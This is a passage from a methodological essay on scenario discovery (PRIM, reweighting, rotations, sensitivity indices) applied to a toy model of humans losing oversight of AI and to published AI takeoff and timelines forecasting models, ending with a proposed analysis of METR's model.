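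Suppose the analyst has 1,000 independent cases from the three-input model. She gives a weight of 1.5 to cases where compute growth (*g*) and takeoff speed (*s*) are both above or both below 0.5, and a weight of 0.5 to the rest. Each input on its own is still spread evenly from 0 to 1. The weighted share of cases in which humans lose oversight rises from 16.7% to 20.8%. For the box with *g* and *s* above 0.5 and governance capacity (*v*) below 0.5, coverage rises from 62.5% to 75%. Density stays at 83.3% because every case in the box has the same weight.

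Unequal weights make an ensemble less informative. The usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

In the example the effective size is 800, so the weighted ensemble is about as informative as 800 equally weighted cases. If the analyst reweights two independent inputs to a Gaussian copula with correlation *r*, the effective size of a large ensemble is about 1 − r² times the original. For 1,000 cases, the effective size falls to about 750 at a correlation of 0.5, 190 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.99. The analyst should also calculate the effective size for the cases inside a box, since a few heavily weighted cases could determine the box's density.

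A simple way to run PRIM on a reweighted ensemble is to draw cases at random in proportion to their weights and run ordinary PRIM on the result. The new ensemble will contain duplicates, though, so the quasi-p-value test would count each copy as a separate draw and make weak limits look significant.

Reweighting also can't recover combinations that the analyst never sampled, because a weight only multiplies an existing case. If she varied the inspection delay from zero to four years, reweighting can't show what happens with a six-year delay. Nor can it show what happens when *s* and *g* differ if they were equal in every original case. This is a good reason to sample widely and independently first and add dependence later.

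The main advantage of reweighting is that one set of runs can serve many distributions. *On the quantification and efficient propagation of imprecise probabilities with copula dependence* (2018) uses this when data are scarce, which can leave an analyst unsure even which copula to use. The method assigns probabilities to several candidate input distributions, estimates the uncertainty about the copula's form and strength, and reweights a single set of runs to match each resulting joint density.

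### Modelling the common cause

A copula reproduces a correlation without explaining it. An analyst who knows why two inputs move together can build the reason into the model and have the model calculate one of them. Clemen and Reilly argue for copulas, but they think conditional judgements ("if this happens, how likely is that?") suit an expert who is reasoning from cause and effect.

In the earlier ensemble, *s* equals *g* in half the cases and is independent of it in the rest. The analyst could explain this mixture by adding a yes-or-no input for whether a shortage of compute is what holds back AI research. If it is, compute growth determines takeoff speed; otherwise, takeoff speed depends on unrelated factors. The ensemble is unchanged, but takeoff speed is now an output, so PRIM no longer uses it to define the box.

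The box with *g* above 0.5 and *v* below 0.5 has a density of 62.5% across all cases, 75% where compute limits research, and 50% where it doesn't. From this split, a policymaker can see when fast compute growth is a warning sign in its own right, which is more useful than knowing that it tends to coincide with a short takeoff.

Analysts can also use the revised model to predict the effect of a policy. Capping *g* at 0.5 lowers the share of cases in which humans lose oversight from 20.8% to 4.2%. As with the cap discussed earlier, the prediction depends on why *s* and *g* move together, so the analyst needs evidence about the mechanism, and a better statistical fit cannot replace that evidence.

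With more inputs, the causes can form a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that feed into it. According to *Belief Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* (2023), Taner and colleagues built one in 2019 to estimate the joint probability of critical scenarios they had already identified. They kept the search for dangerous conditions separate from the estimate of their likelihood, so people who dispute the probabilities can still use the scenarios.

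### Rotating the axes

*Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations* (Dalal, Han and colleagues, 2013) presents PCA-PRIM, a method meant to help PRIM find regions that don't line up with the input axes. It first applies *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most and least. These directions become the new axes, each a weighted sum of the original inputs, and PRIM then cuts along them as usual.

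The three-input model suits this method well. When the inputs are independent, the cases in which humans lose oversight have a quarter as much variance along the direction *g* + *s* − *v* as along any direction at right angles to it. With enough cases, principal component analysis therefore finds that direction as an axis. A single limit on it, *g* + *s* − *v* above 1, gives perfect coverage and density, while an ordinary box with perfect density can cover at most 22.2% of these cases.

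A rule that combines ten unrelated inputs would be much harder to explain, so Dalal and colleagues tested a constrained version, CPCA-PRIM, which mixes inputs only within groups that the user chooses. If an analyst lets it combine the two technical inputs, *g* and *s*, but not *v*, it can use *g* + *s* as an axis. The best box with perfect density then covers 44.4% of the cases of interest, twice as many as before.

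Dalal and colleagues tested PCA-PRIM and a constrained version of it on ten artificial datasets, eight with five inputs and two with fifteen. On average, PCA-PRIM improved on PRIM by 37% and the constrained version by 14%. On the renewable-energy model that Bryant and Lempert had used, both improved on PRIM by about 16%. The renewable-energy result is probably the better guide because, as ter Horst and colleagues point out, the regions in the artificial datasets were deliberately not aligned with the input axes. PCA-PRIM also applies one rotation to the whole ensemble, so it does badly on rings, circles and other shapes whose edges run in several directions. It also handles categorical inputs poorly.

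None of this corrects the sampling. For example, EMA Workbench's example script *sd_prim_PCA_flu.py* loads 1,000 stored runs of a flu model, marks those that end with more than a million deaths in one region, rotates the inputs and runs PRIM, all without drawing new cases or changing any weights. In the AI model, the rule *g* + *s* − *v* > 1 is correct however the inputs depend on each other. But an analyst who found it in cases whose inputs were sampled independently would report that humans lose oversight in 16.7% of cases, even if the inputs were correlated and the true share was 25%.

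Correlated sampling can even distort the rotation. If *s* always equals *g*, the direction with the least variation is *g* − *s*, which is zero in every case and so can't separate cases with loss of oversight from the others. The other new axes no longer line up exactly with the true boundary. Rotation helps with a slanted outcome boundary, but analysts have to deal with correlated inputs separately.

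### Trees with slanted splits

Choosing a different angle at every split of a tree could in principle overcome the limit of a single rotation. HHCART(D), the slanted tree method in the Delft trial described earlier, finds the main direction of variation for each outcome class and uses it to reflect the data into temporary axes. It then finds the best straight split on those axes and converts that split back into a slanted one on the original inputs. If an ordinary split on one input separates the classes better, the method uses the ordinary split.

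Jasper ter Horst had chosen the method from six slanted tree algorithms in his master's thesis. *Thinking Outside the Box* (ter Horst, 2025) compared it with PRIM, CART and PCA-PRIM, first on artificial shapes and then on a model of the European Union's energy transition. On the energy model, the method's complicated rules were in effect simple one-input rules, with extra inputs that made them harder to read and added no insight.

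Growing a deeper tree didn't help much either. On the barbell shape, it reached 83% for both coverage and density, but it needed three regions and seven slanted inequalities. These results are weaker evidence against slanted rules in general than against the algorithms tested, which choose one split at a time and don't limit how many inputs each split uses. Ter Horst and colleagues mention that several researchers have also tried logistic regression, which fits a single weighted sum to the outcome, but they consider its advantages and drawbacks relative to PRIM unclear.

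### Dividing credit between dependent inputs

An analyst may also want to know how much each input matters, whether or not it appears in a box. The standard measure is the *Sobol index*, the share of the variance in an outcome that one input explains:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome *Y* when input *i* has a given value. If the inputs are independent, the indices sum to 100% when the inputs' effects simply add up, and any shortfall is due to interactions. This no longer holds when inputs are dependent, because each input's index also includes effects of the other inputs that vary with it.

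*Shapley effects* use a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, so that the inputs' shares again add up to the total variance. An input's Shapley effect is the additional variance it explains when the inputs are learned one at a time, averaged over every possible order. The table shows both measures for the score *g* + *s* − *v*, with governance capacity independent of the other two inputs.

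| Relation between *s* and *g* | Sobol index of *g*, *s*, *v* | Total | Shapley effect of *g*, *s*, *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33%, 33%, 33% | 100% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| *s* = *g* in half the cases | 56%, 56%, 25% | 138% | 38%, 38%, 25% |
| *s* = *g* always | 80%, 80%, 20% | 180% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| *s* = 1 − *g* in half the cases | 13%, 13%, 50% | 75% | 25%, 25%, 50% |

In the third row, learning either *g* or *s* first explains 80% of the variance, and learning the other afterwards adds nothing, so each averages 40%. In the last row, the Sobol indices add up to less than 100% even though the inputs don't interact. An analyst could easily mistake the shortfall for an interaction.

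Shapley effects add up to 100%, which is convenient for reporting, but they don't show what would happen if someone changed an input. Suppose the score were only *g* − *v*, and *s* still equalled *g*. Takeoff speed would have no effect in the model, yet its Shapley effect would be 25%, the same as compute growth's.

Kardoš and colleagues describe two other approaches. One splits each Sobol index into correlated and uncorrelated parts, which they find hard to interpret. The other, which they adopt, gives each input the two indices described in the previous section. This approach has to remove the correlation from the inputs in some order, and different orders produce different sets of indices. Shapley effects avoid this by averaging over the orders, but the computation grows quickly, since ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders and 1,024 subsets. For scenario discovery, the pair of indices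 is probably more useful, because a large gap between an input's two indices is a sign that another input could replace it in a box.

### What "dependent sampling" means in the Delft thesis

The thesis *A dependent sampling approach to Scenario Discovery* (van Droffelaar, 2020) uses "dependent" to mean that each draw depends on the one before it. It does not present a method for correlated inputs, and its inputs start with uniform distributions.

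The method, *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, starts at one combination of inputs, proposes another and runs the model there. In van Droffelaar's version, it moves to the new combination if the result is of interest or closer to being of interest, and otherwise stays where it is. The runs therefore gather in the regions of interest, which helps when those regions are tiny and the model is slow.

One of van Droffelaar's tests had 50 inputs, only six of which mattered, and two small regions of interest far apart. Given the sizes of the regions, a Latin hypercube sample of 30,000 cases should contain only about seven cases of interest, and she found such a sample inadequate for PRIM. The best of her three algorithms found both regions with 15,000 runs, but 1,000 were too few. The simplest algorithm often got stuck in one region.

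One drawback of this efficiency is that the chain contains few ordinary cases for comparison, so the analyst can't calculate density in the usual way. She also has to define the outcome of interest before sampling and can't reuse the runs for another outcome, as she could with a Latin hypercube sample.

Someone looking for correlated inputs could also misread the results. In the three-input model, *g* and *s* have a correlation of −1/3 among the cases where humans lose oversight, even if they are independent in the full ensemble. Selecting on the outcome creates this correlation, because with slower compute growth, humans lose oversight only if the takeoff is shorter. A Markov chain sample consists mostly of cases where humans lose oversight, so its correlations aren't evidence about how the inputs are related in the world. ter Horst and colleagues call van Droffelaar's method adaptive sampling,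 which is a less confusing name.

### Rerunning discovery under several dependence structures

Nobody knows how the inputs to an AI forecast depend on each other, so the most useful test is to repeat the analysis under several plausible assumptions about that dependence.

1. Fix the outcome threshold, the input ranges and the standard a rule must meet, such as a density of at least 70% and a coverage of at least 60%.
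2. List the dependence structures to test and give a reason for each. Include independence and, where the sign of a link is in dispute, at least one structure with each sign.
3. Build an ensemble for each structure by drawing new cases, or by reweighting old ones if the effective sample size is large enough.
4. Score the original boxes in every ensemble.
5. Run PRIM again in every ensemble and compare the new boxes with the old ones. A box may still score well even though a new search would no longer find it.
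6. Report the share of cases with the outcome, the share in each box, coverage and density for every structure, including those where a box fails.

The next table shows step 4 for two boxes from the previous section. The first requires *g* and *s* above 0.5 and *v* below 0.5. The second requires *g* above 0.75 and *v* below 0.5, with no limit on takeoff speed.

| Dependence | Humans lose oversight | Density of first box | Density of second box |
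|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 16.7% | 83.3% | 62.5% |
| *s* = *g* in half the cases | 20.8% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| *s* = *g* always | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| *s* = 1 − *g* in half the cases | 8.3% | 83.3% | 31.3% |
| *v* = 1 − *g*, *s* independent | 25% | 75% | 75% |

The first box meets the standard in every ensemble, since its coverage never falls below 62.5%. The second has perfect density in one ensemble but fails badly in another, so an analyst should report it only with the dependence under which it holds. As before, even the first box is empty if *s* always equals 1 − *g*, so the conclusion depends on whether anyone can justify such an exact relation. The frequency of the outcome varies threefold across the table, so a rule can pass this test even when the probability of the outcome changes substantially between ensembles.

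*Untangling Robust Decision Outcomes Given Correlations in Climatic and Economic Parameters* (2019), a conference abstract, describes a similar comparison for water planning, using a model of dams around Lake Tana in Ethiopia. The researchers set the correlations between temperature and other inputs to 0%, 30%, 60% and 90%, ran PRIM each time and compared the resulting thresholds. The abstract doesn't report those thresholds, so it is more useful as a design to copy than as evidence of how much rules change.

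*Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* offers a way to test how well a plan holds up under any number of non-uniform input distributions. It challenges "scenario neutrality", its term for the idea that robustness doesn't depend on how analysts generate futures as long as the futures are spread evenly and widely enough.

Clemen and Reilly cite work showing that analysts can ignore a correlation when it is weak, or when the inputs have little uncertainty or little influence on the result. They also describe a cancer screening study in which Lacke lowered the correlations in his model from 0.9 to 0.5 and found that the ranking of the top four policies didn't change.

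For important dependencies, a short list of structures may still miss the worst one. *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs* (2018) searches for it with an algorithm that builds up the dependence pair by pair. Perfect correlation is often the worst case, but the search sometimes finds a worse structure. In the three-input model, for example, humans lose oversight in a third of cases if all three inputs move together in the dangerous direction. That share can get arbitrarily close to two-thirds if the inputs offset one another so that nearly every dangerous case barely crosses the threshold.

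An analyst who knows part of the dependence can narrow such bounds. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) gives an example with two pairs of inputs. The inputs in one pair are independent of each other, those in the other pair have a Gaussian copula with a correlation of −0.85, and the dependence between the pairs is unknown. The method divides each pair's possible values into 400 cells and searches for the matchings between the two sets of cells that give the highest and lowest probabilities of the outcome.

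In the AI model, knowing only that governance capacity is independent of the other two inputs lowers the upper bound from two-thirds to one-quarter. The lower bound stays at zero because takeoff speed and compute growth could still offset each other exactly. To raise the lower bound, a forecaster would need evidence that the two don't move in opposite directions.

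## What AI forecasting models can supply

The three-input model is simple enough to solve by hand. Published models of AI progress have more inputs, from eight to a few dozen, but a computer can run them thousands of times, so an analyst could build an ensemble from any of them. They calculate dates and durations, such as the year in which AI systems can do all the coding at an AI company, but none of the models below calculates whether humans keep oversight. An analyst can search them for the conditions behind an early or abrupt transition, but has to judge separately how dangerous it would be.

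### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. He wanted to know how long AI would take to get from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to readily automating all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. That interval is his definition of takeoff. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures progress by the *effective compute* in the largest training run:

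effective compute = quality of software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do. AI then takes over part of the research on software and chips and part of the work in the wider economy, which raises effective compute further. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* represents this loop with three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function combines capital, labour and effective compute so that plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

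The *training requirement* is the effective compute needed to train fully capable AI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median is 10³⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The *effective FLOP gap* is how many times more effective compute it takes to train fully capable AI than to train AI that can readily do 20% of tasks. His best guess is 10,000 times, and he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

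Davidson gave each parameter a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, and ran 10,000 simulations. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and the aggressive value. *Full Takeoff Model*, the code repository of Epoch AI, the research institute that programmed the model, instead describes the three values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, which would put a tenth of the draws outside the range between the conservative and aggressive values. An analyst would need to check which version she has, because PRIM starts cutting at the ends of each range.

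The model's documentation specifies how its inputs depend on each other, so the model is unusually well suited to the tests in the previous section. Davidson assumed a strong correlation between the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment. He assumed medium correlations between the training requirement and the gap, and between a low training requirement and fast investment growth. Users can edit the rank correlations in a spreadsheet. Davidson thinks he set them too high, which would make extreme outcomes too common.

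He created further dependence by rejecting draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. In those cases, he redrew everything except the training requirement. With a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP and a gap of 100 million, for example, AI could do 20% of tasks after a training run of 10²³ FLOP, but developers had already completed a run about thirty times larger. Low requirements therefore survive only with small gaps. The median gap in the ensemble fell from 10,000 to about 2,000, and an analyst who copied only the correlation spreadsheet would miss this shift.

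In the 2023 ensemble, the median date for full automation was 2043 and the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP, the medians fell to late 2033 and 1.7 years. These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed. Versions of the model with newer data give median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

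Epoch AI has since built a model with a similar loop, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). Epoch AI describes it as combining scaling laws, which relate an AI system's performance to the compute behind it, with a theory of how research drives economic growth. It is designed to study investment, labour markets and overall economic growth. GATE would suit outcome clustering better than a model that produces only dates, because two futures with the same date for full automation may have very different paths for wages and investment.

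### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model relies on *time horizon*, a measure by the AI testing organisation METR, whereas Davidson's training requirement relies on comparisons with the human brain. Time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need to do them. The developers pick a horizon at which AI could replace a company's entire coding staff and extrapolate the trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon.

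The rest of the model is a loop:

1. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks.
2. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run. If chips are scarce, extra coders add little.
3. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI systems' taste also improves with effective compute.
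4. Software efficiency, *S*, grows according to dS/dt = research effort × S^(1−β). A higher β means that good ideas get harder to find more quickly.
5. Training compute multiplied by *S* gives the new effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The developers set the growth of compute and human staff in advance, and the model outputs the dates of several milestones. An *Automated Coder* can replace the coding staff, and a *Superhuman AI Researcher* makes the human researchers obsolete as well. *Artificial superintelligence* exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's takeoff runs from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, so its length isn't comparable with that of Davidson's takeoff.

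Whether takeoff speeds up by itself depends largely on β and on *m*, the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take *b* times as long as the one before:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*, *b* is about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, *b* is below 1 and progress accelerates. In the rest, growth in compute can still produce a short takeoff.

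The model has 33 parameters. Data support some of the values, and the rest are the developers' intuitive guesses. Monte Carlo simulations draw from these estimates, with specified correlations between the parameters for how fast coding improves and those for how fast taste improves. A run takes about a second, so 10,000 runs would take a little under three hours on one processor.

With one developer's settings, the median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030, and takeoff lasted less than three years in 43% of simulations. In his own forecast, he moved the median to mid-2032 to allow for model errors and possible data shortages, and raised the chance of a takeoff under three years to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. A box found in the ensemble would therefore describe the simulations rather than his own forecast.

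An ensemble from one model also hides uncertainty about the equations. With median settings, the group's older *AI 2027* model gave January 2027 for a *superhuman coder*, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The new model gives December 2031. About one year of this delay comes from revised parameter estimates and another from slower projected growth in compute and staff. The other three come from how the model works: two from a smaller early effect of AI on research, including the repair of a bug, and one from adding experiment compute as an input. No amount of sampling within the old model would have revealed those three years. (A correction in January 2026 moved the new model's dates slightly later and made its takeoffs slightly slower.)

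### METR's model with eight parameters

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a much smaller model based on this one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* criticizes the larger model as hard to understand and extremely sensitive to time horizon. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the horizon becomes. According to METR, changing that parameter alone could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

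If PRIM searched the larger model for early dates, it would probably restrict this parameter first and might need to restrict few others. The resulting box's description would be short and accurate within the model, but not very informative. METR argues that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this parameter's value, because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to complete a task lasting several years.

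The smaller model has two equations. Here *L* is human research labour, *C* is compute, *S* is software efficiency and *f* is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

In the first equation, humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each remaining one. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. In the second equation, *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly further progress turns into automation. The fraction of tasks automated approaches 100% but never reaches it.

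METR's range for 1/*v* is 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation multiplies *f*/(1 − *f*) by 99, so *C* × *S* must grow by a factor of 99^(1/*v*), which is about 1,000 at the low end of the range and 240 million at the high end. METR assumes that in early 2026 compute was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, or 13-fold together. At that pace, that growth would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 years at the high end.

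METR's research note gives the median date for 99% automation as both "mid-2032" and "late 2032". Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work and calls the parameter values basically educated guesses. One early reader thought the model assigned an implausibly high probability to 99% automation arriving before 2040.

METR samples each quantity independently from a triangular distribution. Two of these quantities are the sum of α and ζ and labour's share of that sum, which METR uses to calculate α and ζ. If each triangle peaks in the middle of its range, α and ζ have a correlation of about −0.65, because a larger share for labour leaves less for compute. Drawing α and ζ independently would produce a different ensemble, so describing the inputs as independent is incomplete unless the analyst also says which quantities she drew.

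METR's model uses the same series for compute and staff growth in every simulation. PRIM therefore could not use either to define a box, however much it affected the results, unless an analyst first made it an input that varies between simulations.

### How governance enters

None of the three models includes governance. Davidson's estimates don't account for an unusually large effort to slow AI down out of caution. METR expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it, but its equations don't include a deliberate slowdown. In the AI Futures Model, a policy could be represented only by changing inputs such as the growth of compute or staff.

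That may be enough to represent a cap on training compute. An inspection regime is harder to represent, since it could change what companies do with their AI systems without changing how fast capability grows. If an analyst adds a governance score that the equations don't use, the score can't affect the outcomes, and any restriction PRIM places on it will be due to chance.

### Takeoff speed as an output

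In the three-input model, takeoff speed was an input alongside compute growth. In Davidson's model it is a result, and he gives a simple approximation:

length of takeoff = size of the gap ÷ average speed of crossing it

The speed is the growth rate of effective compute. At half a factor of ten per year, a gap of 10,000 (four factors of ten) takes eight years to cross. Those are Davidson's figures without AI's help in research. With that help, his best guess for takeoff is about five years.

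Faster compute growth shortens takeoff, so an analyst who samples the two independently can count the same cause twice. In the score *g* + *s* − *v* from the earlier sections, extra compute growth would raise the score through both *g* and *s*. The score might still be right if a short takeoff did additional harm, for example by leaving governments no time to respond, but *s* would then have to be calculated using *g* rather than drawn separately.

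Free sampling also produces pairs of values that make little sense. Suppose an analyst draws the average growth of effective compute evenly from 0.2 to 1 factor of ten per year, and the length of takeoff evenly from 0 to 20 years. Multiplying the two gives the effective compute gap, and 39% of pairs give a gap outside the range Davidson considers plausible. The analyst could avoid this by sampling the gap instead of the takeoff length, and using the model to calculate the length.

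Written scenarios make double counting easier because they often start from the pace of progress. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, presents five futures ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. These are useful for testing policies, but a modeller who used "intelligence explosion" as an input and then added fast compute growth would count part of the explosion's cause twice.

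A test of the AI Futures Model shows how indirectly a parameter can affect a forecast. Kwa noticed that changing the time-horizon parameter from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four, which was odd because time horizon should matter only before takeoff begins. A developer suspected that takeoff took longer because it started later, when compute grows more slowly. He set the parameter to 0.99, which put the Automated Coder in January 2040 and superintelligence four years and two months later. He then restored the parameter and slowed the current trend in time horizon instead, which put the Automated Coder in December 2039. Takeoff again lasted four years and two months. The length of takeoff seems to depend more on the delay than on what caused it, although he noted that the parameters may also have a smaller, separate effect on coding efficiency.

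Early arrival and fast takeoff therefore tend to go together in the ensemble. Across all simulations, 17% have a *b* at or below 0.7, the value in the old *AI 2027* model, compared with 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. This is partly because some parameters strengthen AI's effect on research both before and after the milestone, and partly because of correlations that the developers put in. Daniel Kokotajlo, another developer, isn't sure the direction of this relationship is right. He suggests that if the milestone comes late, so much computing power may have accumulated that takeoff is extremely fast. To test his idea, an analyst would have to change how the model treats accumulated compute, because reweighting the existing runs would keep the same equations.

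### What changing one input at a time reveals

The usual way to find out which inputs matter is to change them one at a time. Davidson did this by moving each parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value. The training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed in order by the FLOP gap, how much of a doubling in research effort is lost when more people work in parallel, and the returns to software research. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". That description is fair, but the analysis is still worth doing because it takes little effort, is easy to explain, and can expose errors, as Kwa's puzzle about takeoff nearly did.

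The ranking and sometimes even the direction of an effect depend on the outcome. With the training requirement fixed, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but brings full automation forward, because weaker AI systems start to help with research sooner. An analyst would therefore find narrow gaps when looking for short takeoffs but wide gaps when looking for early automation.

In the AI Futures Model, the arrival date of the Automated Coder is most sensitive to the time-horizon parameter, but also depends on the horizon's current doubling time and the horizon required. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves. Changes to these inputs can offset one another. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing faster-than-exponential growth in time horizon with exponential growth delays the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Also assuming that the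 horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to be doing at the time, brings the date back to 2030.

Kokotajlo also doubts that he should hold the other parameters fixed in this comparison. If the horizon grows only exponentially, it never becomes infinite, even when AI outperforms humans at tasks of every length. He would then have to interpret the measure differently and might choose another horizon for the Automated Coder. The growth pattern and the required horizon are therefore dependent because of what they mean, and a correlation estimated from data would not capture this dependence.

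METR improved on the usual design by plotting the median date against each parameter while sampling the others instead of fixing them. Higher β and higher 1/*v* delayed 99% automation the most. Labour's share had little effect, because labour and compute both grow quickly. A median can still hide the effects of particular combinations of parameter values. The table shows this with a rough calculation from METR's equations, giving the year of 99% automation with every other input at the middle of its range.

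| | 1/*v* = 2.85 | 1/*v* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.65 | 2033 | 2037 |
| β = 0.95 | 2035 | 2040 |

Raising β delays the date by about two years, and raising 1/*v* delays it by about four. Raising both delays it by more than seven, about a year more than the sum of the separate delays. An analyst looking for what leads to dates after 2038 would find nothing here by changing one input at a time, although raising both easily produces such a date.

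Davidson and METR both describe combinations in words, in addition to their rankings. METR concludes that a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and a high β. By its own figures, though, slow automation alone is enough to reach 2036 once 1/*v* exceeds 3.6, so the true boundary is probably slanted. Davidson thinks that avoiding full automation by 2060 probably requires both a large training requirement and a narrow gap. These statements are effectively boxes, but neither comes with exact limits, coverage or density, so a reader can't tell how many late futures they miss.

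Davidson assumed a positive correlation between the requirement and the gap, so his route to a late date is rarer in his ensemble than it would be if the two were independent.

### Whether anyone has run the search

As of 7 October 2026, a search had found no published use of PRIM, CART or outcome clustering on an AI takeoff or timelines model. The nearest result was *AI Futures* (2024), an online book that names no authors and is unrelated to the similarly named model above. It starts from the 64 possible combinations of answers to six yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will displace workers and whether democracy will survive. The book links the answers through 22 assumed influences, varies their strength in four ways, and applies hierarchical clustering to the results. The three clusters are "Adaptive Integration" (42%), "Fragmented Disruption" (31%) and "Constrained Evolution" (27%).

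The book concludes that only three futures exist, but the analyst chooses the number of clusters, and the book's summary of its findings reports no comparison with ungrouped data. The "1.3 billion simulated futures" in the subtitle is a count of calculations, including separate ones for each year and economic sector, rather than of futures.

The assumed influences also seem to leave the answers nearly independent. The book gives its most likely combination of answers a probability of 11.6%. Multiplying the probabilities of the more likely answer to each of the six questions, as if they were independent, gives 11.3%. The influences may still have changed the individual probabilities.

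### A proposed run on METR's model

The following design is a proposal that nobody appears to have carried out. METR's model is the best place to start because it is small, its code is public, and its sensitivity analysis gives a clear expectation to test. The first five rows of the table use METR's ranges. The next two replace the model's fixed growth rates with variable inputs centred on METR's values, and the last row adds governance.

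| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of α + ζ | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Diminishing returns to software research, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Compute growth until 2029 | 1.8 to 3.4 times a year |
| Growth in research staff until 2029 | 1.3 to 2.7 times a year |
| Length of a pause in compute growth | 0 to 4 years |

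The pause starts when AI can do 75% of research tasks. The model calculates that date, so only the length of the pause is an input. After 2029, compute and staff grow at METR's rates except during the pause. Software efficiency initially grows at METR's rate of fivefold a year in every case.

A case is of interest if 99% automation arrives before 2031. A date suits this model better than a takeoff threshold because METR intends the model to predict timelines and leaves out the superhuman research taste that could speed up progress after that point. The analyst should repeat the search with 2030 and 2032 as thresholds, and once more for arrival after 2036 to test METR's own rule.

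For the search, she draws 10,000 cases by Latin hypercube sampling, with all inputs uniform and independent. METR's triangular distributions would leave too few cases at the extremes. About 320 of the 10,000 uniform cases combine slow automation (1/*v* above 3.6) with a high β (above 0.9), compared with about 40 under triangular distributions that peak in the middle. She can reweight the cases to match the triangular distributions afterwards.

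She then runs PRIM with 5% slices and at most three restricted inputs. The box should reach a density of at least 70% and a coverage of at least 60%, the example standard from the previous section. It has to meet that standard in five new ensembles of 10,000 cases each, which she draws only after fixing the box's limits.

| Ensemble | Rank correlation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | Ordinary held-out test |
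| Shared revenue | Compute and staff growth, +0.7 | The same income pays for both |
| General difficulty | β and 1/*v*, +0.5 | Progress may be hard in several ways at once |
| Reactive governance | Compute growth and pause length, +0.5 | Faster growth may alarm governments |
| Racing | Compute growth and pause length, −0.5 | Competitors may relax rules to keep up |

The sizes of these correlations are guesses, so the analyst should also try larger ones. She shouldn't add a correlation between compute growth and later software growth, because METR's first equation already makes software progress depend on compute and the correlation would count that effect twice.

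She should also compare the box with the best rule that uses only one input. If limits on β and 1/*v* alone do as well as anything else, PRIM will have quantified what METR's sensitivity analysis already suggested. A box that needs a limit on compute growth or the pause would be more interesting, since companies and governments can influence those directly. She should finish by rerunning PRIM in each ensemble, as in the earlier procedure.

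All the held-out cases come from the same equations, so they can test the box but not the model. METR thinks a test against data from before 2026 is probably infeasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. A comparison with the AI Futures Model is a partial substitute, because that model uses the same equation for diminishing returns. Its median β is about 0.32, close to the bottom of METR's range of 0.3 to 1. β is one of the two most influential inputs in METR's model, so an analyst should find out why the two models differ on it before relying on a box that restricts it.

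## Clustering expert judgements about AI futures

The forecasting models in the previous section leave out governance, rivalry between states and who builds advanced AI first. Analysts can survey experts on these topics and look for groups in their answers. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, who all worked at the US government's National Intelligence University, made an early attempt in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Their survey answers date from 2022, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

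### Fourteen dimensions and fifteen million combinations

The method builds on *general morphological analysis*, a way of structuring problems that are hard to quantify. The analyst lists the dimensions of the problem and a few possible conditions for each, then combines one condition from every dimension. Each combination describes a possible future.

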